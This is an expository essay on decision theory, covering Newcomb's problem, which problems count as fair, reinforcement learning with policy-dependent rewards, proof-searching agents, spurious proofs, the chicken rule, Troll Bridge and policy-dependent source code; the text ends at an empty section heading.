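In Nesov's world3(), a reader who considered only the argument would take both boxes, because the prediction came from a separate program. Here the prediction also comes from the argument, so the same reader takes one box. A decision theory only has to try both policies and return the better one, without searching for proofs. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing averages $101,000, so one-boxing is still better.

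A twin becomes a second call to the policy, and so does agent2(), Nesov's program that is written differently from the agent but always agrees with it. The commenter said that a world meant to contain a copy of the agent has to include the rule by which the copying happens, because otherwise it contains an unrelated agent.

The world can be written as a function of the agent's policy instead of as a literal table. The commuter's world for ten mornings would have 10^616 rows as a table, but as a function of her policy it might take only a few lines of code, including the employer who predicts her. The commenter's class is therefore much wider than the class of lookup tables, which Nesov had rejected as too restrictive.

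The format can also handle correlations that an agent should ignore. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study finds a gene that makes people prone to abscesses and inclined to chew gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die, compared with 8% and 11% among everyone else. Chewing gum therefore protects both groups, even though it is evidence that a person carries the gene.

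The function for this world takes the policy as input, draws the gene at random, runs the policy to see whether the agent chews gum, and applies the matching death rate. If half of all people carry the gene, chewing gives a 48.5% risk of death and not chewing gives 55%. The function cannot include the gene's influence on who chews, because the policy is supplied from outside. The format therefore recommends chewing gum and taking one box, both of which Yudkowsky wants a decision theory to recommend.

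But whoever models these problems has to decide that the predictor reads the policy and the gene does not. Gibbard and Harper, who defend two-boxing, held that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as problems like the gum problem. Someone who agrees could write a world that fills the closed box at random before running the policy, and the function would then recommend taking both boxes.

### Problems that only one theory can win

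Slepnev preferred worlds that take no input and contain the agent as a subroutine, because a human mind runs inside the universe it is trying to control. The commenter replied that this loses the distinction between a question and its answer, and between an answer and the procedure for finding it. It also allows what he called stupid problems, such as a world that pays a dollar if the source code of the agent's decision theory, read as a number, is prime. Two agents with the same policy may get different payoffs in such a world, and neither can change its payoff by choosing differently.

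Other examples reward agents for reasoning in a particular way. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, imagines someone who pays an agent $10 only if it chooses X over Y because X comes first in the alphabet. An agent that chooses X because it wants the money gets nothing. If we judged decision theories by this problem, choosing alphabetically would beat every sensible theory. If the world sees only the policy, it has to pay every agent that picks X, and any agent that understands the rules will pick X.

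A problem can punish agents for using any decision method. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Decisions are not about changing the world* considered whether an agent could escape by listing the possible worlds and picking the action with the best expected payoff, but pointed out that a problem could punish agents for doing exactly that.

The defender of the rule also described the well-posed problems as exactly those that would not change if the agent could rewrite itself after reading the problem and before the world starts. An agent facing the prime-number world would want to add characters to its code until the number was prime. In the two-row version of Newcomb's problem, an agent could turn itself into a one-boxer, but a good decision theory would have returned that policy anyway.

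Nesov saw no harm in the prime-number world. Every action there has the same outcome, so an agent can consider the problem and correctly conclude that its choice makes no difference. More generally, he thought it was a mistake to ask which problems we may put to an agent. Once somebody has built the agent, its design determines how well it does in every situation, fair or ridiculous. The agent can safely ignore a fact only if it doesn't care about that fact's influence.

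Someone comparing decision theories needs a test that scores agents by their policies, not by which theory they use, and the policy-only rule provides one. Nesov was thinking of someone who has to build an agent and can't choose which problems it will face. The rule can be right for comparing theories even if Nesov is right about building agents.

### Which problems count as fair

In 2010 Yudkowsky made a similar distinction. He called a problem *decision-determined* if every step in working out the payoff depends on the agent only through what it chooses in some decision it faces during the problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice matters when the predictor fills the box and again when the agent takes its pick. The agent's name, genes and reasoning never enter the calculation.

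Records of past results can't establish that a problem is fair in this sense. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. But everyone who took B had a gene that makes people react badly to it. B would have made people without the gene ill for only a day. The payoffs matched the choices, but only because of who had chosen B, so one has to look at how the problem produces its payoffs.

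Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails Yudkowsky's test because, as Nozick specifies in a footnote, the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent that takes only the closed box after a coin toss therefore does worse than one that reasons its way to the same choice, which Yudkowsky counts as sensitivity to the algorithm. But if a policy can include probabilities, "one-box half the time" is a third policy with its own payoff, and the predictor responds only to the policy. What counts as fair therefore depends partly on how broadly one defines "policy".

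Causal decision theorists use a different criterion for which problems are fair. Gibbard and Harper wrote that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrational people will get rich. Yudkowsky replies that Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who takes one box, even an agent that chooses by alphabetical order, so it isn't rewarding irrationality or penalising the followers of one theory. But he grants that causal agents do at least as well as any others on *action-determined* problems, where the payoff depends only on actions the agent has already taken. A causal decision theorist can say that only these problems are fair.

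Updateless theories accept a wider class of problems than Yudkowsky's class. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, they treat a problem as fair if the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input, including inputs it never receives. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees tails gets $10,000 only if it would have paid if asked on heads. The 2011 scheme allows this because a world can run the policy on any input.

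| What the payoff may depend on | Example | Who accepts it as fair |
|---|---|---|
| Actions already taken | A bonus for each day the commuter cycled | Causal decision theory |
| Choices the agent faces at some point | Newcomb's problem | Timeless decision theory |
| Choices it would make on any input | Counterfactual mugging | Updateless decision theory |
| The agent's source code | A dollar for a prime number | None of these |

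Each theory in the table also accepts the problems in the rows above its own. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an odd example for the third row. After each action, the environment simulates the agent on the same history with every reward set to zero. It gives a reward of +1 if the agent would have acted the same way and −1 if not. This rewards agents for ignoring rewards, though an agent that works this out and starts to ignore rewards does so because of the rewards.

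Yudkowsky admits that some problems from ordinary life fall outside even his class. He discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a stranded traveller promises to pay a driver for a lift out of the desert. The rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the traveller would owe $100 once home. A selfish driver will stop only if the traveller seems likely to pay. If the driver could read the traveller's future choice perfectly, the problem would be decision-determined. But real drivers judge by blushes and stammers. Some honest people blush easily, and some people sincerely believe they will pay and then don't, so the payoff depends partly on the traveller's beliefs and ways of thinking.

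Yudkowsky invents an agent called Gloria who makes the best choice in every decision-determined problem, provided she knows how the problem works. Faced with the real desert, Gloria says "not applicable". Yudkowsky still thinks a decision theory should handle such cases, and asks "what is the use of objecting that real life is unfair?" Nesov's complaint about lookup tables therefore also applies, in a milder form, to the policy-only rule. An employer who can tell that the commuter had to think hard before turning up may treat her differently from a colleague who did so without deliberating.

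### Who finds the function

The commenter said he knew of no important aspect of the world that his format couldn't capture. Nesov asked, "But who does the capturing?" and added that he knew of no solvable question whose answer one couldn't write on a sheet of paper, but the fact that an answer can be written down doesn't help anyone find it.

Choosing between the two rows of the correct Newcomb table is trivial. The hard part is discovering that the prediction follows the policy, and whoever wrote the table had already done that. Nesov thought the purpose of updateless decision theory was to make this discovery. In his view, the commenter saw no need for the theory because the commenter had already assumed what it was meant to discover.

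The commenter called his format a refactoring, which is a reorganisation of code that doesn't change its results, and said that anything proved in one format would carry over to the other. Translating in one direction is straightforward, since filling in the agent's policy turns world(policy) into a world with no input. Translating in the other direction requires finding every place where a result follows the agent's decision and putting a call to the policy there. Slepnev's world() marks these places with the name agent(). In world2(), one of these places is agent2(), but nothing in the code identifies it as one. The argument from the halting problem applies here too, so no program can make this translation correctly for every world.

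In practice, the rule relies on whoever writes the problem. Someone who overlooks the predictor can write a function that takes a policy and defines all its symbols, and still get two-boxing as the answer. Soares and Fallenstein treat choosing between policies and working out what would follow from each as separate insights, and the commenter's format includes only the first. The commenter said the two of them were talking past each other and proposed resuming after he had written a post building up his definitions from scratch.

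### States, acts and propositions

Decision theorists faced this question about tables long before 2011. In the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, a decision problem has *states*, which the agent's choice doesn't affect, and *outcomes*. An *act* is a function that gives an outcome for each state. The familiar payoff table for Newcomb's problem has this form, with "full" and "empty" as states, and two-boxing pays more in both columns. But one can also draw the columns like this:

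| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither row is better in both columns, and one-boxing is the better choice if the predictor is likely enough to be right. A causal decision theorist will object that these columns aren't proper states. If the box is full, taking only that box *makes* the predictor right, so the choice affects which column the agent is in. A one-boxer has a similar objection to "full" and "empty". Savage's framework requires states that the choice doesn't affect, but the user has to identify them.

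The policy-only rule fits into this framework if policies replace acts. The state is then how the predictor works, which no policy changes, and the contents of the box become part of the outcome. This gives the two-row table.

Savage's method of deriving probabilities from preferences also requires the agent to rank every possible function from states to outcomes. With two states and the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem, there are 16 such functions. The agent can choose only two of them, and the other 14 include one that pays $1,001,000 even if the closed box is empty.

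In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, with mathematical help from Ethan Bolker, removed the separation between states and acts. In their framework, everything the agent thinks about is a proposition, including "the box is full" and "I take one box". Each proposition has a probability and a desirability, and the agent never has to rank connections that it considers impossible. The agent can express the dependence between choice and prediction as a probability, such as a 99% chance that the box is full if it takes one box. Causal decision theorists such as Joyce also have versions of their theory that use this framework, so adopting it doesn't commit anyone to one-boxing.

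When impossible propositions are left out, an agent that becomes certain it will take one box loses the proposition "I take both boxes" and can no longer assign a value to two-boxing. The definition of dependence by proof failed in the same way once the reasoner could prove that it would not take an action. Savage's agent, by contrast, can evaluate acts it is certain it won't perform.

### Agents outside and inside the environment

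*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two ways of modelling an agent. In a *dualistic* model, the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through actions, and the environment has no other information about the agent. This is accurate for a chess program. In a *physicalistic* model, the agent is part of the environment, which has a hidden state containing facts about the agent that the agent doesn't know, such as the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

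If *s* is the hidden state, *a* the action and *e* what the agent then observes, the physicalistic model is

```
P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)
```

The middle factor makes the action depend on the hidden state. A dualistic agent in Savage's style needs only a list of the probabilities of each result for each action. There are two obvious ways to get this list from the model. A causal decision theorist uses the same probabilities for the hidden state whatever the action, while an evidential decision theorist revises them in light of the action.

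Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the box is full half the time. Under the causal list, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Under the evidential list, they are worth $990,000 and $11,000. Nesov's question about who does the capturing applies here too, because both lists describe the same predictor and the choice of list decides the answer. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Savage's formulation needs someone to specify whether to act causally, evidentially or in some other way. They also cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing, so philosophers would not agree on which list to write.

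Their model has to leave the agent some uncertainty about its own actions, because an evidential agent can't condition on an action with probability zero. They also find that evidential decision theory can be extended in two ways to an agent that makes several choices in a row. In one version, the agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state based only on its next action, and in the other, it updates them based on its whole policy. Causal decision theory has only one natural extension to sequential choices.

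### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that have earned the most reward. Its standard model is dualistic, meaning that it treats the agent as separate from its environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a policy as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and adds that one usually doesn't distinguish between agent and policy. The model leaves out how the agent computes its policy.

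In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues use a *Newcomblike decision process*, in which the reward and the next state can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as its action. Their everyday example is a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and nobody knows which to expect, careful driving may be better. But if everyone knows that this type of car is always careful, other drivers cut it off.

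In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability that the agent will one-box and predicts one-boxing with that same probability. If the predictor predicts one-boxing, the agent gets 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing. Otherwise, the agent gets 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing.

| Chance that the agent one-boxes | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average from the policy |
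|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing is worth 5 more in every row, but the last column shows that an agent earns more the likelier it is to one-box.

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the reward for each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. Such a learner always finds that two-boxing gives a higher reward, so it moves down the table. Its own reward falls from 7.5 to 5, even though at each point it is shifting towards the action with the higher reward.

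They prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy at all, the policy must be *ratifiable*, which means that while the agent follows it, no other action would give a higher reward than the ones it takes. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it ends up choosing the action with the highest estimate. If another action gave a higher reward, the learner would eventually detect this and switch. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent that always one-boxes could get 15 by taking both boxes. The learner can settle only on two-boxing, for a reward of 5.

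A learner that stops experimenting only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes yield equal reward. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. So a learner that gave up on two-boxing early could one-box forever, but only because it never found out what reward two-boxing would yield.

Bell and colleagues also show that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in one of two cities, and the agent gets a reward of 10 if it is in the other. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action that looks best can't do this, so its policy never settles.

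These results depend on the predictor reading the agent's probabilities. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor instead forecast the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent couldn't randomise unpredictably, this would be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. With an accurate enough predictor, one-boxing would then pay more whenever the agent tried it.

The same problem has come up in *performative* reinforcement learning, where using a policy changes the environment, as when a routing service changes the traffic it routes drivers around. Researchers in this field have mostly looked for *stable* policies, which are the best response to the environment they produce. By this definition, two-boxing is stable and one-boxing is not. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for finding stable policies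 that are not optimal, and seeks an algorithm that finds the optimal one.

Even stability can be hard to achieve. Earlier guarantees assumed that a small change in the policy changes the environment only slightly. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that, without this assumption, a learner can still reach local stability by randomising over several policies. Local stability means that no small adjustment to the policy brings a gain. Global stability also rules out gains from switching to any other policy, and in some environments every mixture falls short of it by at least a fixed amount. In both cases, Mandal evaluates the alternative policy in the environment that the old policy produced. A causal decision theorist evaluates two-boxing the same way, with the contents of the box as the predictor left them.

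Bell and colleagues suggested that a learner might avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies, though they didn't know how practical that would be. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that compares policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1 and the closed box $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p* and the predictor has accuracy *α*, the average payoff is

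```
10 × [α × p + (1 − α) × (1 − p)] + (1 − p)
```

Going from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1 changes this by 20*α* − 11, so one-boxing is better when *α* is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it.

Aryal and colleagues present this as a success for infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent judges each policy by its worst case among the hypotheses it takes seriously. But this test involved no uncertainty about the environment, so the worst-case rule made no difference, and they say an evidential agent would also one-box. The agent succeeded because it compared whole policies using the correct payoff function. The researchers had put the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy into the agent's model of the world, and they note that it had nothing to learn.

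## Inferring the dependence instead of assuming it

In the policy-only format, whoever writes the world function has to notice that the prediction follows the policy. Slepnev wanted the agent to notice this itself. His agent has the source code of agent() and the world, and nobody marks the places where its decision makes a difference.

### A search through proofs

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* chooses its action like this:

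1. It goes through every proof up to a fixed length and keeps those that end in a statement of the form "agent() = *a* implies world() = *u*".
2. When the search is over, it finds the statement with the highest payoff *u*.
3. It returns the action *a* from that statement.

The search always finishes, whereas an agent that simulated world() would simulate itself forever. Slepnev suggested that if the search finds nothing of the right form, the agent could return zero or pick an action at random.

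In Slepnev's own world(), the prediction and the choice are both calls to agent(), so the agent can prove what each action pays without looking inside agent() at all. Nesov's world2() is harder, because a separate program, agent2(), makes the prediction. Suppose the agent hasn't yet worked out how agent2() is related to it. The most it can prove is

```
agent() = 1  implies  world2() = 1000000 or 0
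agent() = 2  implies  world2() = 1001000 or 1000
```

A causal decision theorist could stop here and take both boxes, since the second line is better by $1,000 whether the closed box is full or empty. Slepnev's agent instead counts only statements that give a definite payoff, so its list is empty and it falls back on its default.

It needs a proof that agent2() = agent(), but it doesn't have to know which value the two programs share. If agent2() is a copy of agent() with the symbols renamed, the proof can show that the two programs start in matching states and that each instruction keeps them matching, so they finish with the same output. If agent2() uses a different method, the proof may take more mathematics, such as the proof that adding the numbers from 1 to *n* gives the same result as the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

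With that equation, the agent can rule out $0 and $1,001,000, because both require the prediction to differ from the choice. One payoff is left on each line:

```
agent() = 1  implies  world2() = 1000000
agent() = 2  implies  world2() = 1000
```

The agent returns 1 and gets the million. But if the proof of the equation is longer than the search limit, the agent never finds it and again has an empty list.

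Slepnev agreed that all this is completely impractical. He thought a more realistic agent might be a "listener" that takes proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory, and checks them.

### Moral arguments and ambient control

The final pair of implications is Nesov's moral argument for one-boxing. In a comment on *Controlling Constant Programs*, he explains that the agent needs no axiom requiring it to act on such a pair, because its program is written to do so.

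The agent cannot go on to prove that it will return 1, because it would have to show that its search won't also find a proof that two-boxing pays more. The search could find such a proof only if the agent's axioms were inconsistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. An onlooker who assumes the axioms are consistent can easily predict the agent's choice.

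When the agent acts on a moral argument, it exerts what Nesov calls ambient control through every computation whose result it can relate to its own. "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere," he writes, and part of the agent's task is to find out where its decision matters.

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail story to show how far this can go. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if studying the code makes him confident that the agent will pay. If the agent is a causal decision theorist, she treats his forecast as settled, because nothing she does now affects the old copy, so she pays once the virus is out.

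Soares and Fallenstein's proof search first looks for a policy that provably leads to the best outcome, in which the agent loses nothing. Paying doesn't lead to that outcome, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. The search returns "refuse", because the copy he studied would then also refuse, and he would never release the virus. No one has to specify beforehand that the agent controls the researcher's forecast.

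The method is less helpful when the other party also has a choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, each can prove that their moves match. Slepnev said that if the payoffs were changed slightly so that they differed between the players, the agents would be "back to square one". Each would then need to prove what the other will do. But the other agent also searches for proofs, and predicting it means assuming that its search won't find a contradiction.

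### The choice between $5 and $10

Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and nobody is predicting anything. The world's code returns 5 for the first action and 10 for the second. This decision is easy, but a proof-searching agent can get it wrong.

The difficulty is that an implication is true whenever its first half is false. The table shows which statements are true for each action the agent might take.

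| Statement | If the agent takes $5 | If the agent takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking $5 implies a payoff of 5 | true | true, vacuously |
| Taking $10 implies a payoff of 10 | true, vacuously | true |
| Taking $10 implies a payoff of 0 | true, vacuously | false |

An agent that believes the statements in the top and bottom rows will take the $5. Both statements are then true, so the agent never believed anything false. A commenter on Slepnev's post made the same point about an agent that works with probabilities. Its reasoning module could be 99% sure that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5, in a world that pays 1,000 for action 1. The agent takes action 2 and both implications turn out true, so testing the module for false beliefs would not reveal the problem.

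One might hope that an agent which insists on proof would be safe, since proving the statement in the bottom row seems to require knowing that the agent won't take the $10. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that it isn't. Slepnev then built an example, which he published as cousin_it in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). (UDT is updateless decision theory.)

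His agent gets its proofs from a helper program. If the helper supplies a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. This helper looks for a proof of only one statement, X: "if the agent takes $5, the payoff is 5, and if it doesn't, the payoff is at most 5."

1. Suppose X has a proof. The helper will find it, and the agent will check it, accept it and take the $5.
2. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of X is true. The agent has not declined the $5, so the second half is vacuously true.
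3. So if X is provable, X is true. Anyone can see this by reading the code of the agent, the helper and the world, and the proof system can establish it in the same way.

So far this shows only that a proof of X would make X true. It doesn't show that such a proof exists. By *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. The helper therefore finds its proof, and the agent takes the $5.

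The theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then X is true".

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove S, and it can also prove that S is provable. Putting these together, it can prove X.
2. We already know that if X is provable, X is true. So if S is provable, X is true.
3. That is exactly what S states, so we have just proved S.
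4. Since S is provable, X is true, and the system can follow this whole argument and prove X itself.

Slepnev's original agent would take the $10. It finishes its search before acting, and the proof that taking $10 pays 10 is very short, so the best payoff on its list is at least 10. His example needs a helper that skips this natural proof and looks only for the bad one. In the comments, Nesov calls this a kind of motivated scepticism.

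But Slepnev warned that someone could build such a helper by accident. Suppose the world does a long calculation before paying the $10. The natural proof has to follow that calculation, so it becomes long, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stays about the same length. If the designer makes the sensible choice to have the helper start with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs, the helper may then find the spurious one. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the same helper would lead the agent to the right action for the wrong reason, so a test on that problem wouldn't reveal the flaw.

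### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The usual repair is to add a rule that if the agent ever proves it will not take some action, it takes that action immediately. Decision theorists call this the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose the agent with the extra rule finds a proof of X. According to X, taking the $10 implies a payoff of at most 5, but according to the world's code, it implies a payoff of 10. Together these prove that the agent does not take the $10, so under the rule it takes the $10. Finding a proof of X therefore no longer makes X true, so the argument can no longer use Löb's theorem. This works only if the agent looks for the contradiction before it acts on X.

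As Nesov put it in 2012, the chicken rule guarantees that the agent can never prove an action impossible unless its reasoning system is compromised. If it proved an action impossible, it would take that action and make the conclusion false. The definition of logical dependence by proof required a reasoner who cannot prove any of the agent's actions impossible, and an agent with the chicken rule meets that condition by design.

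Another suggestion was to give the agent a small chance of changing its mind at random, so that it could never be certain of its action. Slepnev asked how the randomness would work in Newcomb's problem. If the agent and the predictor's copy of it share a random draw, whoever wrote the problem has in effect told the agent where its copy is. If their draws are independent, the agent can't learn anything about the prediction from what happens when it changes its mind at random, so it still has to work out the logical connection between the two programs.

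### Troll Bridge

The LessWrong post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem in which the chicken rule itself seems to make an agent choose badly. The post credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and being blown up is worth −10. In the simplest version, the agent reasons with Peano arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Almost every mathematician is confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

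The agent looks for proofs of what each action pays and takes the best, and it isn't fooled by the $5 and $10 problem. It can nevertheless reason like this:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing pays −10, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I would only cross if I had also proved that crossing pays something better.
3. My logic would then give two different payoffs for something I actually do, so it would be inconsistent.
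4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing really does pay −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing pays −10.

The agent wades through the stream. *Troll Bridge* accepts this choice, since an agent that acts only on proof can't prove its own logic consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But it objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded, because the agent is reasoning as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

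An agent that weighs probabilities can also refuse to cross, even though it could treat its own inconsistency as a small risk. Suppose it follows a version of the chicken rule and crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. If the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, it prefers the stream, so it would cross only because of the rule, and then the bridge would explode. Löb's theorem again makes the agent certain that crossing leads to an explosion. It refuses to cross even if an explosion would lose it only a millionth of a point and a safe crossing would gain it 10.

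Experience doesn't help either. The post describes an agent that uses *logical induction*, a method for gradually learning which mathematical statements to believe. The agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, but once it discovers the argument above, it never crosses again.

A reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it must have proved itself consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply compared this to chess, in which a player has to work out where a move leads before deciding whether it would be mad to play it. If she first assumes that only a mad person would play it, and that a mad person would also blunder for the rest of the game, every unfamiliar move looks terrible. The reply seems right about chess, but Troll Bridge is a stranger case because the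 troll really does punish madness. The reply also said that Troll Bridge might simply be too hard a problem to require an agent to solve.

The post calls this a catch-22 because agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but every version of Troll Bridge in the post exploits some form of that rule. Giving up the rule would require another way to avoid spurious proofs, perhaps a full account of *logical counterfactuals*, which are statements about what would follow if a program returned something other than its actual output.

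### A graph of computations

Yudkowsky and Soares approach the problem by asking what a decision theory has to supply. All the theories they compare give an action *a* the value

```
EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of  P(o, if a) × U(o)
```

where U is how much the agent values an outcome. The theories differ in how they read "if *a*". Evidential decision theory treats *a* as news, while causal decision theory, as Kocurek formulates it, asks what would hold if the agent chose *a*.

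An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows why the reading matters. A sensible person can pick up either a $1 note or a $100 note. If we learned that she took the $1, we would suspect she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who buys $1 notes for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 in her actual, ordinary situation, she would have been $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100.

Functional decision theory reads "if *a*" as "if my decision function returned *a*". One can draw this as a graph in which the function is a single node with arrows to everything that computes it. Newcomb's problem looks like this:

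```
decision function --> agent's choice ---------------> payoff
decision function --> prediction --> closed box ----> payoff
```

To evaluate one-boxing, the agent sets the node on the left to "one-box" and follows the arrows. The prediction changes with the choice, and the payoff is $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist would change "agent's choice" and leave the lower line unchanged.

A graph can also include chance, which the proof search can't easily handle. Suppose an opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein draw two arrows into the opponent's move, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a random source. In their version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent then gets an average of 0.8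 × 2 = 1.6 by cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 by defecting, so it cooperates.

Someone still has to draw the arrows in the graph. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate model of the world consists of molecules, not algorithms, so an agent would have to recognise that some collection of molecules implements its own algorithm, even if that copy is obfuscated or written in a foreign programming language. The graph also needs the right arrows to any rough models of the agent that other agents may use to make their decisions. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general way to construct such a graph.

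The proof search has the advantage of needing no arrows, because a proof about the whole world program has to take every copy of the agent into account, wherever it is. But the search has to find a proof, and there may be none if an opponent has only a rough idea of the agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares have no account of how to reason about a function returning an output it doesn't actually return, but they regard this as a technical problem. Mathematicians work out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. People can also notice when others are predicting them and think about what follows.

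The mathematicians are a weaker example than they seem, because they can reason about the conjecture both ways only while nobody knows whether it is true. Once somebody proves it, assuming that it is false will imply everything, just as assuming "I take the $10" does for an agent that has proved it won't. An agent therefore needs either a way to avoid proving what it will do before it chooses, or an account of how to reason about actions it has proved it won't take.

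### Different choice, different code

Yudkowsky and Soares considered letting the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, a supposition that doesn't sound impossible. They rejected this because a predictor forecasts the agent's actual function. To make the prediction match the different function, the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as though the actual function behaved like the different one, and so would again be supposing something impossible.

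In 2020 Jessica Taylor proposed that when we consider an action the agent didn't take, we suppose its code was different from the start. She imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A. It feels free to do X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A with the same observations and finds that A returns X. The robot would still like to believe that it could have done Y, but a world in which A returns Y is logically incoherent.

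Taylor answers that if the robot had done Y, its code would have been some other program, B, instead of A. Its programmers would have written B, and the robot and anyone who inspected it beforehand would have seen B. She calls this *policy-dependent source code*. A world like this contains no contradiction, though the robot has to accept that what it sees now can depend on what it does later.

The idea also removes the need for the chicken rule. A spurious proof relies on the agent's code to show that the agent won't take the $10. Taylor's agent can accept that program A never takes the $10 and still consider taking it, because if it takes the $10, it isn't running A.

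Abram Demski was unsympathetic at first. Suppose an agent has faced the choice between $5 and $10 many times, with the $10 always on the left, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite that experience. The most likely world containing such code might be very different from the actual one. Going right might even usually pay $100 there, in which case the agent would go right and collect $5.

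Demski developed the objection with a series of programs that normally go left but have an exception written into them. The tenth program, for example, goes right whenever it has played at least ten turns and has gone right on at most a tenth of them. Suppose one in ten of the worlds that produce these programs is far richer than the real world. Then one of the first ten or so programs probably belongs to a rich world. If it is the tenth, going right looks very good to the agent each time its share of right turns falls to a tenth, because only an agent that goes right at that point could be living in the rich world. The agent goes right until its share is above a tenth, and does so again the next time the share falls that low. Demski thought such an agent might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time, though he admitted that he had not been rigorous about how it would reason.

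Taylor agreed that this was a problem but thought logical counterfactuals had a worse one. To use them, the agent has to imagine that a program which maximises its winnings goes right when left is obviously better. If an agent goes right, she said, the more reasonable conclusion is that it isn't maximising its winnings. An agent starts with an idea of its own goals, and its behaviour may show that the idea was wrong. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in the way he had described.

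Taylor's reply shows that her imagined worlds are easier to make sense of, but not that they are the right worlds to consult about a $10 note. To choose well there, the agent needs to imagine its code changing while the notes stay the same. In Newcomb's problem, it needs to imagine the contents of the box changing along with its code. The graph left open the question of what to hold fixed.

Another commenter suggested the smallest possible change, a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as a special case of her idea. It would handle the rich worlds, since hardly anything else has to differ. But she had also noted that a troll could punish an agent for crossing a bridge for a stupid reason, such as having inserted a special case into its own code.

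### Forgetting, and where the search stands

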